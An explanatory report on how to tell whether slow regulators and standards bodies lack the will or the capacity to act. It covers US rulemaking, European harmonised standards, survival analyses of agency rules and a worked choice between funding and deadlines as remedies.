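# Unwilling or unable: how to tell why a regulator or standards body is slow

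## What it means for a body to be unwilling or unable

Regulators and standards bodies often start work on a rule and leave it unfinished for years, and the people who need the rule can seldom see why. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the US Department of the Interior change how it applied environmental review to offshore drilling. The department opened a review of its procedures in October 2011. More than six years later it had taken no further step, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018), and a court ruled that it could not force the department to decide.

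Some outsiders will say that the department's leaders did not want to burden the oil industry, and others that they had too few people and more urgent work. The dates don't support one explanation over the other, and each calls for a different remedy.

In this report, a *body* is any organisation whose job is to write rules or standards or to oversee others, whether a government agency, a non-profit under an agency's supervision or a committee of members. A *proposal* is a rule or standard that someone has started or formally requested but that is not yet in force. *Will* is how ready the people who direct a body are to use its time and political standing on a given proposal. It is specific to each proposal, so the same board may push hard for one rule and neglect another.

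*Capacity* means the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and working procedures that a body could apply to a proposal if it chose to. A body can have some of these and lack others. An agency may have plenty of lawyers but nobody who can measure the hazard in question. Money buys staff and expertise, though slowly. An agency can also lose legal power while keeping everything else. In 1998 Congress forbade the Department of Transportation to spend anything on preparing fuel-economy standards that differed from the existing ones. The department concluded that it had no discretion and for years kept the standard for light trucks at 20.7 miles per gallon, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013) records. Procedure, the least visible part of capacity, consists of the meetings, approvals, votes and translations that turn a draft into a decision.

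Most bodies also have a *superior*, meaning whoever controls their money, their appointments or their permission to act, such as a president, a minister, a legislature or a supervising agency. In the United States, the president recently gained more control over independent agencies. The law used to protect many of their heads from dismissal without cause, but on 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court held such protection unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the president may now remove the heads of most independent agencies at will, with the Federal Reserve as the main exception.

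### The stages of an American rule

An American rule starts with a statute in which Congress either orders an agency to write the rule or merely allows it to. In Anglers Conservation Network v. Pritzker, a federal appeals court held that nobody could sue to make the Secretary of Commerce prepare a certain kind of fishery plan, because Congress had provided only that the Secretary "may" prepare one. An agency's leaders can therefore block a rule under a permissive statute by never starting work on it, and even under a mandatory one they can postpone it until someone persuades a court that the delay is unreasonable. Congress can also stop the work at this or any later point by banning spending on it, as it did with fuel economy.

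Staff then write a draft, which the agency's leadership must approve. *Federal Rulemaking Process*, a summary by the US firearms regulator ATF, places White House review immediately after that approval and again before the final rule. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the president's budget office, does the review. Since a 1981 order by President Reagan, most agencies have needed OIRA's approval before publishing a rule (Stuessy, 2025). OIRA's staff examine the cost-benefit analysis, collect other departments' views and check that the rule fits the president's policy preferences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). If OIRA does not clear a rule, it stays unpublished, and the public sees only that the agency has produced nothing.

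Independent agencies were not subject to this review until 2025. The White House then told them, in its *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), to submit their rules at all stages, including the advance notices that may precede a proposal, and to begin complying fully by 21 April.

Once OIRA has cleared the draft, the agency publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and takes comments, typically for at least 30 days. Commenters cannot stop a rule, but they can add to the agency's work, because it must review the comments and publish its responses with the final rule. The agency's leaders set the pace of that work, and they can leave a proposal inactive at this stage without announcing it.

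The final draft goes back to OIRA, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Congress may overturn it by a fast-track resolution. Opponents may sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. Even before anyone sues, agency leaders who expect a lawsuit have a reason to spend extra years on the supporting evidence, or to leave the subject alone.

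### The stages of a European standard

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard requested by the European Commission. Firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Three recognised organisations write these standards: CEN, which covers most sectors, CENELEC, which covers electrical technology, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies, and their members can stop a standard before drafting begins.

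They can do so because the members vote on whether to accept the Commission's request. The *Internal Regulations* of CEN-CENELEC (2026) require at least 55 per cent of the votes cast for approval at CEN, and the countries voting yes must hold at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries that voted. Members from countries with slightly more than 35 per cent of that population can therefore block a decision, however many smaller countries are in favour. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71 per cent of the weighted votes. The same thresholds apply to adopting new projects and approving the finished standard. A project also needs at least five members to commit to taking part, so a proposal can fail because too few countries volunteer.

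A working group of experts then writes the draft. The draft can proceed only if the group reaches consensus, which the convenor judges with the group's agreement, as CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* sets out. CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal* recommends allowing at least 50 weeks for drafting and 18 more for dealing with comments later. An outside consultant must assess the text against the legislation before the public sees it, and the group must address the consultant's remarks. Some requirements are exacting, such as the ban on phrases like "sufficiently strong" that nobody can verify objectively.

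The public enquiry comes next. CEN allows five weeks for editing and about two months for translation and national preparation, after which the members have 12 weeks to vote and comment. The committee must decide on every comment, including those from countries that voted yes. If the draft passes, the committee may skip the second vote as long as it accepts no technical changes and no negative assessment from the consultant is outstanding. If the Commission requested the standard, the committee cannot stop work on its own, because only the Technical Board, on which the national members sit, can approve that.

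CENELEC's members have eight weeks to cast the second, formal vote, with no extensions. If the vote fails, the Technical Board decides what happens next. CENELEC's *Formal Vote* also voids a project when the committee delivers its final draft more than four weeks late, although the committee's secretary can ask once for a tolerance of 39 weeks. To someone reading the record from outside, a project cancelled because its committee was overworked can therefore look as though somebody decided to kill it.

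CEN and CENELEC count each vote on requested work twice, once for all members and once for members from the European Economic Area (EEA) alone. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, the EEA count decides if the two results still conflict after discussion. CEN considers an approved text ratified one month after the positive result, and translation and publication follow.

Even then, the standard does not carry its legal effect, the presumption of conformity, until the European Commission has reviewed it against the legislation and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Commission can therefore delay a standard that it requested itself. It tries to avoid finding problems late by sending observers to the meetings, as it does in the committee drafting standards for the EU's AI Act.

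### Four explanations of delay

A proposal can stop at any of these points for four reasons. The body's leaders may not want to act. The body may lack the means. Someone else, usually a superior, may be preventing the body from acting. Or waiting may be justified because facts that could change the rule are still coming in.

Any of these reasons could explain Interior's unfinished review. Its leaders may not have wanted to slow drilling, or the few people who understood environmental review may have been busy with permits. The White House may have discouraged a decision. The department may have been waiting for better evidence about what makes wells fail. A new president took office in January 2017, during the delay, so the reason could have changed.

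A body may be unwilling to act for several reasons. Commentators tend to cite *regulatory capture* first, in which a body serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. Capture does happen, and the Congressional Research Service lists it among the causes of delay, along with administrative error, misplaced priorities and mismanagement. Leaders may also oppose a rule on ideological grounds, fear losing in court, or care more about another rule. An industry's hostility to a proposal is poor evidence of capture, because leaders who fear a lawsuit from the industry will leave a rule unfinished just as leaders who serve the industry will. The presence of industry experts on European committees is even weaker evidence, because those committees are designed to have industry experts help write the standards.

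In *The Administrative State's Passive Virtues* (2014), the law professor Sharon Jacobs writes that agencies sometimes hold back to avoid a backlash and save political capital for later. This motive is more sympathetic than the usual explanations of inaction, which she lists as lassitude, personal bias and the influence of interest groups. One of her cases is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which made utilities separate the sale of electricity from its transmission in the wholesale market but put off the same question for retail sales, citing "difficult jurisdictional issues". That phrase could describe a gap in legal power, a fear of litigation or plain prudence. Michael Sant'Ambrogio, whose work Jacobs cites, suggested that courts presume any rulemaking that takes more than two years to be unreasonably delayed. Jacobs would rather let a few badly motivated delays pass than have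 judges sharply limit agencies' freedom to hold back, and she concedes that motive is notoriously hard to discern. An agency that holds back for strategic reasons still counts as unwilling in the sense used here, since its leaders could act and have chosen not to use their political capital on this proposal now.

Justified waiting is a separate case with its own legal literature. In *The Law of "Not Now"* (2014), Sunstein and Vermeule ask when an agency may lawfully defer a decision. They reason that an agency with limited resources must set priorities, often by its own assessment of what matters most, and that the law therefore gives it considerable freedom over timing. They add that deferrals often follow from an administration's general policy and are at least potentially open to challenge. Case law summarised by the Congressional Research Service shows the limits of this freedom. An agency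 is in a weak position if it misses a deadline set by Congress. Where Congress set no deadline, most courts weigh the length of the delay, the interests it harms, the agency's competing priorities and any bad faith.

Having "more important things to do" is a legitimate reason for an agency to say "not now," but it is hard to classify as unwilling or unable because it combines a shortage with a preference. The agency might reach the proposal if it had twice the staff, or with its current staff if its leaders ranked the work differently.

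A claim to be waiting for facts is easier to check. Somebody should be able to name the missing facts, say who is collecting them and explain how they could change the rule. If nobody is collecting them, one of the other explanations is more likely. Whether the wait is justified also depends on the harm that continues in the meantime, so a pause that is sensible for a labelling rule may be indefensible for a rule on a toxic chemical.

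### Whose will, and why it matters

Calling an agency unwilling is shorthand, because the people in it may want different things. Staff may finish a draft that their leaders never sign. Leaders may want a rule that their staff dislike and write slowly, which leaves the leaders willing but unable to issue it promptly. A commissioner who drops a rule for fear that a superior will dismiss them is unwilling in one sense and prevented from acting in another, and more American officials are in that position since the Slaughter decision.

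A standards committee may have no leader whose wishes decide whether it is willing to act. Its members decide by vote, so a minority large enough to block a proposal can make the whole committee look reluctant. Absent members make willingness even harder to judge, because a national body that sends no expert may be opposed, indifferent or short of money.

The diagnosis matters because the common remedies address different causes. Extra money won't help if a body's leaders will spend it on something else, nor will a deadline if the body has nobody to do the work. Neither helps much when a superior is holding the proposal back. The Commission's reform plan of October 2026, which still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, combines remedies for more than one cause. It would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels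 Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, partly by letting other organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. That could help if the existing committees are short of experts. The plan's binding deadlines, described in Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), will help more if the committees could have finished sooner.

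## Why a long delay does not by itself reveal its cause

How long a body takes to finish a proposal depends on how much work the proposal needs, how many people do that work and how long they wait for someone else. A simple formula puts these together:

time to finish = work / (staff × share of staff assigned) + time spent waiting on others

Work is measured in person-months, where one person-month is what one employee gets done in a month. The number of staff represents the body's capacity, and the share of them assigned to the work represents its will. Waiting time covers anything outside the body's control, such as a White House review.

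Suppose a rule needs 240 person-months of work. Body A employs 40 people, but its leaders have little interest in the rule and assign 10 per cent of them to it. Body B employs four people and assigns them all. Both therefore have four people working on the rule and, if neither has to wait for anyone else, finish in 60 months. Body C employs 40 people and assigns half of them, so it completes its draft in 12 months, but its superior then holds the draft for another 48. All three take five years, so an outsider cannot identify the cause from the length of the delay alone.

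In practice, leaders who want to stall can add work by ordering another study, which makes the delay look like the result of a heavy workload. Staff numbers also mean little without a count of the body's other jobs. Steinbacher and Steinebach's *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* studies this as a "burden-capacity gap" between the policies a government has to implement and the administrative capacity available for them. A body with 40 staff and 20 equal rules to write has two people per rule, half as many as body B. If A's leaders assign only 10 per cent of their staff to one rule because Congress has ordered nine others of the same size, it would be harsh to call them unwilling.

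### Changing one thing at a time

Outsiders can tell A, B and C apart by watching how a change affects each one. The table shows the total months each body would need if only one thing changed before work began.

| Change | Body A | Body B | Body C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Staff doubles and all the new people go to other work | 60 | does not apply | 60 |
| Staff doubles and leaders assign the same share as before | 30 | 30 | 54 |
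| New leaders assign half the staff, or everyone at B | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| The superior stops holding drafts | 60 | 60 | 12 |

Doubling the staff halves B's time but does not speed up A if A's leaders assign the new staff to other work. The *resource test* uses this difference: an observer finds a period when a body's staff or money rose while its leaders and the pressures on them stayed the same, and checks whether the stalled work sped up. Holland applies this reasoning in *Why all the illegal street vending?*, noting that Bogotá's police budget rose while operations against street vendors fell.

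The resource test fails if A's leaders keep assigning 10 per cent of their staff out of habit. Eight of the 80 people then work on the rule, and A finishes in 30 months, as B does. An observer would conclude that A had been short of people, although its leaders could have finished in six months by assigning all of the original 40. A faster pace after a budget increase is therefore weak evidence of incapacity unless the observer can see where the new people went. An unchanged pace is better evidence against incapacity, provided that the new staff have the right skills and have had time to learn the job. It does not prove that the body's leaders are unwilling, because C hardly speeds up either.

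The *incentive test* checks whether a body speeds up when its leaders or the political pressure on them change but its resources do not. If new leaders at A assign half of its staff to the rule, they cut its time to 12 months. New leaders at B can't do the same, because all of its staff are already working on the rule. A body that speeds up without new resources probably had staff to spare.

There are exceptions. B's new leaders might halve the scope of the rule and finish in 30 months, or they might arrive in month 55 and take credit for a draft their predecessors had almost completed. C can also be mistaken for A, since a new American president usually replaces an agency's leaders and changes what OIRA will clear at about the same time. And when new leaders make no difference, it may be because they share their predecessors' priorities.

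### What a similar job can reveal

Staffing and leadership may not change for years. In the meantime an observer can look for a *comparison task*, a similar job that the same body did with the same resources but without the political cost. If A wrote a technically similar but uncontroversial rule in a year, its staff evidently know how to write such rules. How much this should change anyone's opinion depends on how likely a quick finish would have been under each explanation. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

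new odds of unwillingness = old odds × (chance of the evidence if unwilling / chance of the evidence if unable)

Suppose an observer initially considers a body equally likely to be unwilling or unable to write the stalled rule. The observer expects a body that is merely unwilling to write that rule to finish the similar one quickly 60 per cent of the time, and a body that is unable to do so 20 per cent of the time. A quick finish is then three times as likely under unwillingness, so it raises the probability of unwillingness from 50 to 75 per cent. A slow finish, expected 40 per cent of the time from an unwilling body and 80 per cent from an unable one, would lower that probability to 33 per cent. An observer who first put unwillingness at 20 per cent would reach only 43 per cent after a quick finish and would still consider lack of capacity more likely.

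The same arithmetic shows why the length of the delay is such poor evidence of its cause. A and B were both certain to take 60 months, so a delay of that length is equally likely with either and leaves the odds unchanged. Five years of delay is evidence against the body having been willing, well staffed and free to act, but it doesn't favour any one explanation of what went wrong.

The factor of three is an assumption, and it should shrink as the two jobs become less alike. An uncontroversial rule is often less work, because nobody is threatening to sue and the staff can write a shorter justification. Work on the easy rule may also have delayed the hard one, if a body with four employees assigned all of them to the easy rule.

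Obstruction by a superior complicates the result further. Suppose that unwillingness, incapacity and obstruction start out equally likely, and that a superior who obstructs the stalled rule leaves the similar one alone, so the body again has a 60 per cent chance of finishing the similar rule quickly. If it does finish quickly, the probability of unwillingness and of obstruction rises to 43 per cent each, and that of incapacity falls to 14 per cent. The observer then has good reason to doubt that the body lacked the means, but cannot tell whether its leaders or its superior held up the stalled rule.

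### Why the blame may not divide

It may be impossible to say how much of a delay is due to will and how much to capacity, because the formula multiplies staff by the share assigned. A body produces nothing if it has a thousand employees but assigns none of them to the work, or if it is fully committed but has no employees.

Body D assigns a quarter of its eight staff to a rule, and those two people need 120 months to finish it. A better-run body assigns half of its 16 staff, and those eight people finish in 30 months, 90 months sooner. Doubling either D's staff or the share it assigns, with no other change, would save 60 of those 90 months, or two thirds. The two contributions therefore add up to 133 per cent of the delay. If D made both changes in turn, the first would save 60 months and the second 30, whichever change came first. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty, because the fractions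 of a disease attributed to several exposures can sum to more than 100 per cent, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they can divide the gap between staffing and assignment, but the split depends on which body D is compared with. D is four times slower than the better-run body, and staffing and assignment each account for a factor of two, so each explains half the gap on a logarithmic scale. D is also four times slower than a body with 32 staff that, like D, assigns a quarter of them, but in that comparison staffing explains the whole gap.

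In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974), the geneticist Lewontin objected to this kind of division in debates about genes and environment. If two men each build part of a wall, counting their bricks shows fairly how much each did. But if one man only prepares the mortar and the other builds, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show who contributed more. Lewontin distinguished choosing between rival causes from apportioning causes that act together. Whether a body resembles A or B is a question about rival causes, which evidence can settle. Staffing acts together with the other causes of D's delay, so we can't assign it a share of that delay.

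Lewontin also warned that how much variation a cause appears to explain depends on how much that cause varies in the population studied. If ten agencies had identical staffing, priorities would account for every difference in speed that came from inside the agencies, yet each might still write rules faster with more people. It is safer to ask how many months a particular change would save at a particular body. For D, doubling the staff while keeping the share the same would save 60 months.

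### How incapacity can resemble disobedience

The formula treats staff and the share assigned as independent, but a staff shortage can also weaken the will to comply. In Huber and McCarty's model (*Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, 2004), bureaucrats in a low-capacity bureaucracy have less reason to follow legislation, so the politicians who must rely on them find it harder to get the actions they want.

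In *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, Huber and McCarty model a legislature that passes a law permitting a range of outcomes. A bureaucrat attempts some action, but the result differs from the attempt by a random error of up to Ω (omega). A large Ω means low capacity. The legislature can observe the result but not the attempt. If the result falls outside the law and the legislature detects this, the bureaucrat is penalized. A bureaucrat who tries to comply can therefore be penalized for a mistake, and one who disobeys can escape a penalty because the result happens to fall within the law.

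The bureaucrat weighs the risk of the penalty against the appeal of a preferred policy. When errors are small, even a slight move towards that policy makes a breach much likelier. When errors are large, the result owes so much to luck that the same move hardly alters the risk, and the bureaucrat might as well aim closer to the preferred policy. As long as the expected penalty is fairly small, the furthest that any law can pull the bureaucrat's action away from that policy is

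distance = π / (θ × Ω)

Here π is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. θ rises with the chance that the bureaucrat's action, rather than a later intervention by the president, courts or legislature, settles the final policy. Doubling the largest possible error halves the distance. Huber and McCarty call this the compliance effect. They separate it from the more obvious efficiency effect, which is the value a policy loses when officials carry it out badly.

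Their model concerns the content of policy rather than its speed, but similar reasoning applies to deadlines. If an understaffed body will probably miss a deadline however hard it tries, trying offers its leaders little protection, and they may assign their few staff to work they prefer. A superior who sees only the missed deadline cannot tell whether they tried. In the delay formula, the shortage has then reduced both the staff and the share assigned. New money might increase both, but it may never come. Huber and McCarty conclude in the 2004 paper that politicians in countries with weak bureaucracies have little incentive to reform them, so a shortage can last without anyone having planned it.

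The evidence for the model is only suggestive. In the decade before the US civil service reform of 1883, each Congress made an average of about 240 changes to the federal code. By around 1920, when the reform's provisions covered 80 per cent of the federal workforce, the average had passed 1,300. Huber and McCarty say that this pattern does not establish a causal link, and much else changed in those decades.

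A lack of expertise can look even more like a lack of will. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models fields in which the firms hold most of the relevant knowledge. Regulators in these fields struggle to build their own expertise, so they depend heavily on the industry and its willingness to regulate itself. A regulator in that position would tend to move at the industry's pace, and its critics would probably call it captured.

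### What it takes to show capture

The economist George Stigler advised scholars to deduce the intended effects of a regulation from its actual effects. By that reasoning, a regulator that keeps small firms waiting while large ones get quick decisions must be serving the large ones. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) tests this inference with a mathematical model of a regulator that resembles the US drug agency and favours no producer.

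In Carpenter's model, a regulator watches evidence of harm accumulate and must choose when to approve a product. Approval is hard to reverse, and a dangerous product would damage the agency's reputation, so the regulator keeps waiting for more data even after the apparent benefits exceed the apparent risks. Firms that submit many products can expect faster approval because the regulator is less uncertain about them, and this includes some firms with below-average reputations for safety. The first product for a disease also tends to be approved faster than later, better ones. Large, established firms therefore do well and small firms wait longer, even though the regulator is neutral and has enough staff. Carpenter concludes that the usual evidence for capture is often "observationally equivalent" to evidence for other explanations.

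In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that critics who allege capture should offer an account of the public interest that someone could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Critics should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring evidence of intent may leave some real capture undiagnosed, but they think over-diagnosis is far more common.

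Few cases meet this standard. Scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is a prediction by an interested observer, not direct evidence of what the commission did. They think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished US airline regulator, probably comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there they find it hard to prove that the industry played a deliberate role.

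Capture could still explain an unfinished rule. Carpenter and Moss use the term *corrosive capture* for cases in which firms make regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires, and a rule that firms had stalled would fit. But A's 10 per cent assignment shows only that its leaders chose other work. A critic would need evidence of what the industry did to influence that choice before calling A captured. Someone deciding how to get the rule finished may not need that evidence, since a deadline can put pressure on leaders whatever the reason for their reluctance.

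### Choosing a remedy without knowing the cause

Legislators and the public seldom have proof of what is causing a delay when they have to act. Doctors face a similar problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's solution. They calculated the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value, and the doctor should treat when the probability is above that threshold.

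Suppose a legislature can give a slow body either more money or a binding deadline, and suppose the following success rates, invented for the purpose. Money gets the rule finished 70 per cent of the time if the body is unable and 10 per cent of the time if it is unwilling. A deadline works 10 per cent of the time if the body is unable and 50 per cent if it is unwilling. With p as the probability that the body is unwilling, the chances of success are:

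money: 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p = 0.7 − 0.6p

deadline: 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 0.1 + 0.4p

Money and the deadline are equally likely to work when p is 60 per cent, with a 34 per cent chance each. Money is the better choice below that point and the deadline above it. When p is 50 per cent, money has a 40 per cent chance of working and the deadline 30. The quick finish on a similar rule raises p to 75 per cent, which is enough to reverse the choice, because the deadline then has a 40 per cent chance of working and money only 25.

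The threshold is above 50 per cent because money works more often on a body that is unable than a deadline does on one that is unwilling. It changes if those success rates change. If courts often strike down rules that agencies wrote in a hurry, a deadline might work on an unwilling body 40 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the legislature should then prefer money until p reaches 67 per cent.

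Doctors must also decide whether a test is worth ordering before they treat. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a range of probabilities in which more investigation makes sense. Below that range the doctor can leave the matter alone, and above it treatment can start at once. With the original success rates, studying the comparison task is worthwhile only if p starts between 33 and 75 per cent. Below 33 per cent, money would be the better choice even after a quick finish, and above 75 per cent, the deadline would be better even after a slow one. If p starts at 50 per cent, checking first and then choosing the better remedy raises the overall chance of success from 40 to 46 per cent.

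A superior may be holding the proposal back, but this possibility does not affect the choice between money and a deadline if both would work equally badly in that case. A deadline is still the better remedy when unwillingness is more than one and a half times as likely as incapacity, and money is better when it is less. The legislature may, however, do better to confront the superior.

A legislature can also learn from a remedy that fails. If it starts from even odds, provides the money and still gets no rule, the probability that the body is unwilling rises to 75 per cent, high enough to justify a deadline. But the legislature would have to wait at least 30 months before it could say that the money had failed, because body B would need that long to finish even with twice the staff.

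## Statistical studies of thousands of rules

At any given time, some agencies are better staffed than others and some get on better with the president, so researchers who compare thousands of rules don't have to wait for one body's budget or leadership to change. American rules suit this method because agencies publish notices in the Federal Register and list their planned and unfinished rules twice a year in a government catalogue, the Unified Agenda.

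### Missed deadlines

The simplest statistic is a count of missed deadlines. From 1995 to 2014, agencies missed more than 1,400 of the 2,684 rulemaking deadlines for which Congress had set a date, according to *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says*, a summary by R Street, a libertarian think tank, of its own research. Government auditors found a higher rate at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which was late with 256 of the 338 actions that amendments to the Clean Air Act required, as Wu notes in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025).

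Late rules are evidently normal, but counting them doesn't show whether an agency was reluctant or had an impossible deadline. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act required agencies to write more than 400 rules within a year. By May 2023 they had written 224. Critics blamed the agencies, while the agencies and some legislators blamed Congress for setting the deadlines too short. R Street's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015) lists unrealistic deadlines and the lack of consequences as two of the strongest reasons for lateness. The first suggests that an agency lacked the means to comply, and the second that its leaders had little reason to hurry.

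*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines speed agencies up modestly. By its calculation, which Wu cites, agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for significant actions. These averages leave out the worst delays, because a rule that an agency never finishes has no completion date.

### How survival analysis works

Medical researchers face this problem when some of their patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use *survival analysis*, which lets them include what they know about those patients without guessing when they will die. Political scientists apply the same method to rules. They estimate the *hazard*, which is the chance that an agency will finish a still-unfinished rule in the next day or month.

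Suppose agencies propose 100 rules on the same day and finish 20 in the first six months. The hazard for that period is 20 per cent. If they finish another 20 in the next six months, the hazard rises to 25 per cent, because only 80 rules were left. If the study ends there, the other 60 stay in the data as rules that took at least a year.

The most common version is the Cox model:

hazard = baseline hazard × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

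The baseline can rise or fall as a rule gets older. Each x is a measured factor, such as the agency's staffing, and its b, estimated from the data, shows how strongly that factor is associated with speed. If b is 0.2, one more unit of x multiplies the hazard by exp(0.2), or about 1.22, which means that the agency is about 22 per cent more likely to finish a pending rule at any given moment. Including several x's lets researchers compare agencies that differ in staffing but have similar workloads, though they cannot adjust for differences that nobody measured.

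### Agencies that wait for a better moment

*The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* describes Potter's 2017 survival analysis of more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. The rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency and perhaps punish it. Potter attributes this to *slow-rolling*, in which an agency deliberately delays a rule, often to wait for a better political moment. When the political climate is friendly, agencies rush to lock their rules in.

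Potter measures an agency's will indirectly, by estimating how hostile its overseers are likely to be and inferring its intentions from its response. An agency that expects hostile judges might also take longer because it is writing a more careful justification. Potter tested for this and found that the complexity of the rules did not explain the delay. Her test accounts for the amount of work in a rule but not for the number of people available to do it, and it does not rule out that a hostile president slowed some rules directly, through appointees or OIRA.

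An agency that deliberately delays a rule may still want it badly, like the agencies Jacobs describes, which hold back to save political capital. A deadline might hurry the agency's leaders, but it could also force them to publish just when their opponents are best placed to overturn the rule.

### Shortages at the White House

In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) examined more than 22,000 rules that OIRA had reviewed. Politics influenced how long reviews took, but reviews also took longer when OIRA had too few staff or too much work. Low capacity even limited the president's ability to speed up priority rules.

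Bolton and colleagues compared a single office, OIRA, with itself at different times, which comes closer to testing the effect of resources than comparing different agencies would. It still doesn't isolate that effect, because presidents and the rules they cared about changed over the same years.

Their result makes obstruction harder to diagnose. A superior who holds a draft for four years, as body C's did, may have nobody free to read it, even though an outsider would naturally assume that the superior dislikes the rule. If the problem is a lack of readers, more money for the superior might help.

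Formal review is also just part of OIRA's influence, but researchers had data only on that part. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that OIRA may intervene behind the scenes before a rulemaking formally begins, and that agencies spend time preparing for its objections.

### Capacity across 152 agencies

Of these studies, Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, makes the most detailed attempt to measure capacity and political control together. He started with 115 million federal personnel records from 1998 to 2021, in which the same employee appears once a quarter. From these he picked out people in occupations that involve making policy, such as lawyers and budget analysts. For each agency he then combined five figures:

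- the number of these policy staff
- the share of them with a college degree
- their average length of service
- their average salary
- their share of the agency's white-collar workforce

A statistical model set the weights from patterns in the data. The capacity scores average zero and range from −2.38 to 3.59, with a standard deviation (the typical spread) of 0.68. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission score high, and the Departments of Agriculture and Homeland Security score low.

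The score measures what an agency's staff could do, whether or not they do it. The Federal Trade Commission has a high score, although for decades it largely avoided writing antitrust rules, in part because its earlier rulemaking had provoked a political backlash. Under President Biden it issued a rule on unfair methods of competition, which Bednar calls the first of its kind. The commission therefore seems to have been unwilling to write one type of rule. The score leaves out contractors and workload, and it captures management quality only by assuming that agencies with a larger share of policy staff organise them better.

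Bednar followed 5,161 rules that 152 agencies proposed during the first terms of Presidents George W. Bush, Obama and Trump. The agencies finished 64 per cent of them before the term ended. He measured the time from when an agency published its proposal to when it sent the final version to OIRA, or published it if OIRA had no power to review it. This leaves out the time spent drafting the proposal. His results also don't show obstruction during OIRA's final review, because a rule that OIRA held for years at that stage would still count as quick.

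He used two indicators of the president's control over an agency because he had no direct measure of how much its leaders wanted a rule. One was the agency's legal independence, based on features such as whether its leaders are protected from dismissal. The other was the ideological distance between the president and the agency, based on federal executives' ratings of whether agencies lean liberal or conservative. He also adjusted for the number of rules each agency already had in progress, its likely use of contractors, and which president was in office.

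Bednar reports that an agency with capacity one standard deviation above the average was 57 per cent more likely than an average agency to finish an ongoing rule at any given time, and that an agency one standard deviation below was about 26 per cent less likely. Agencies that were more independent of the president, or further from the president ideologically, were slower.

The 57 per cent figure probably overstates the effect at a typical agency. In Bednar's model the effect of capacity depends on independence and ideological distance, and his main coefficient for capacity, 0.57, applies when both are zero. No agency in his data is at zero distance from the president. If he entered these measures without rescaling them, their reported averages of 0.86 and 2.04 give:

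effect of one point of capacity = 0.57 − (0.19 × 0.86) − (0.07 × 2.04) ≈ 0.26

One standard deviation of extra capacity (0.68 points) then raises the hazard by about 20 per cent, and one standard deviation less lowers it by about 16 per cent. These differences still matter for an agency with hundreds of rules to write.

#### Control without capacity

Bednar also concludes that presidential control barely matters in a low-capacity agency. In his estimates for the full set of rules, one standard deviation more independence from the president lowers the hazard by about 23 per cent in a high-capacity agency and about 4 per cent in a low-capacity one. Giving a president more power over a poorly staffed agency would therefore hardly speed it up, as one would expect if will and capacity multiply.

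The support for this conclusion is uneven. Bednar analysed all the rules, those from executive agencies alone, and those from agencies that the president had publicly made a priority. Greater capacity was associated with faster rulemaking in all three analyses. The *interaction terms*, which test whether control matters less where capacity is low, were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only in the analysis of all rules. Among executive agencies they changed sign, though neither was distinguishable from zero. The finding about control therefore depends heavily on including the independent commissions, which differ from executive agencies in many other ways.

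A more basic limit is that Bednar compared agencies with one another. Their capacity scores changed so little over time that he could not test whether the same agency speeds up when its capacity rises. The Securities and Exchange Commission may write rules faster than Homeland Security because its staff are more expert, or because its rules raise fewer difficulties. Bednar measured capacity before each president took office, so a president's new rules cannot have created the capacity that seemed to speed them up, but this does not account for lasting differences between agencies. A legislature therefore cannot use the gap between the two agencies to determine whether more money would help Homeland Security.

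Large staff cuts began in early 2025, and Bednar predicts in a postscript that lost capacity will constrain President Trump's second-term agenda more than any lack of control. The cuts may give researchers the changes in staffing within agencies that his data lacked, but new leaders and new priorities arrived at the same time, which makes the effect of the cuts harder to isolate.

#### Who sets the agenda

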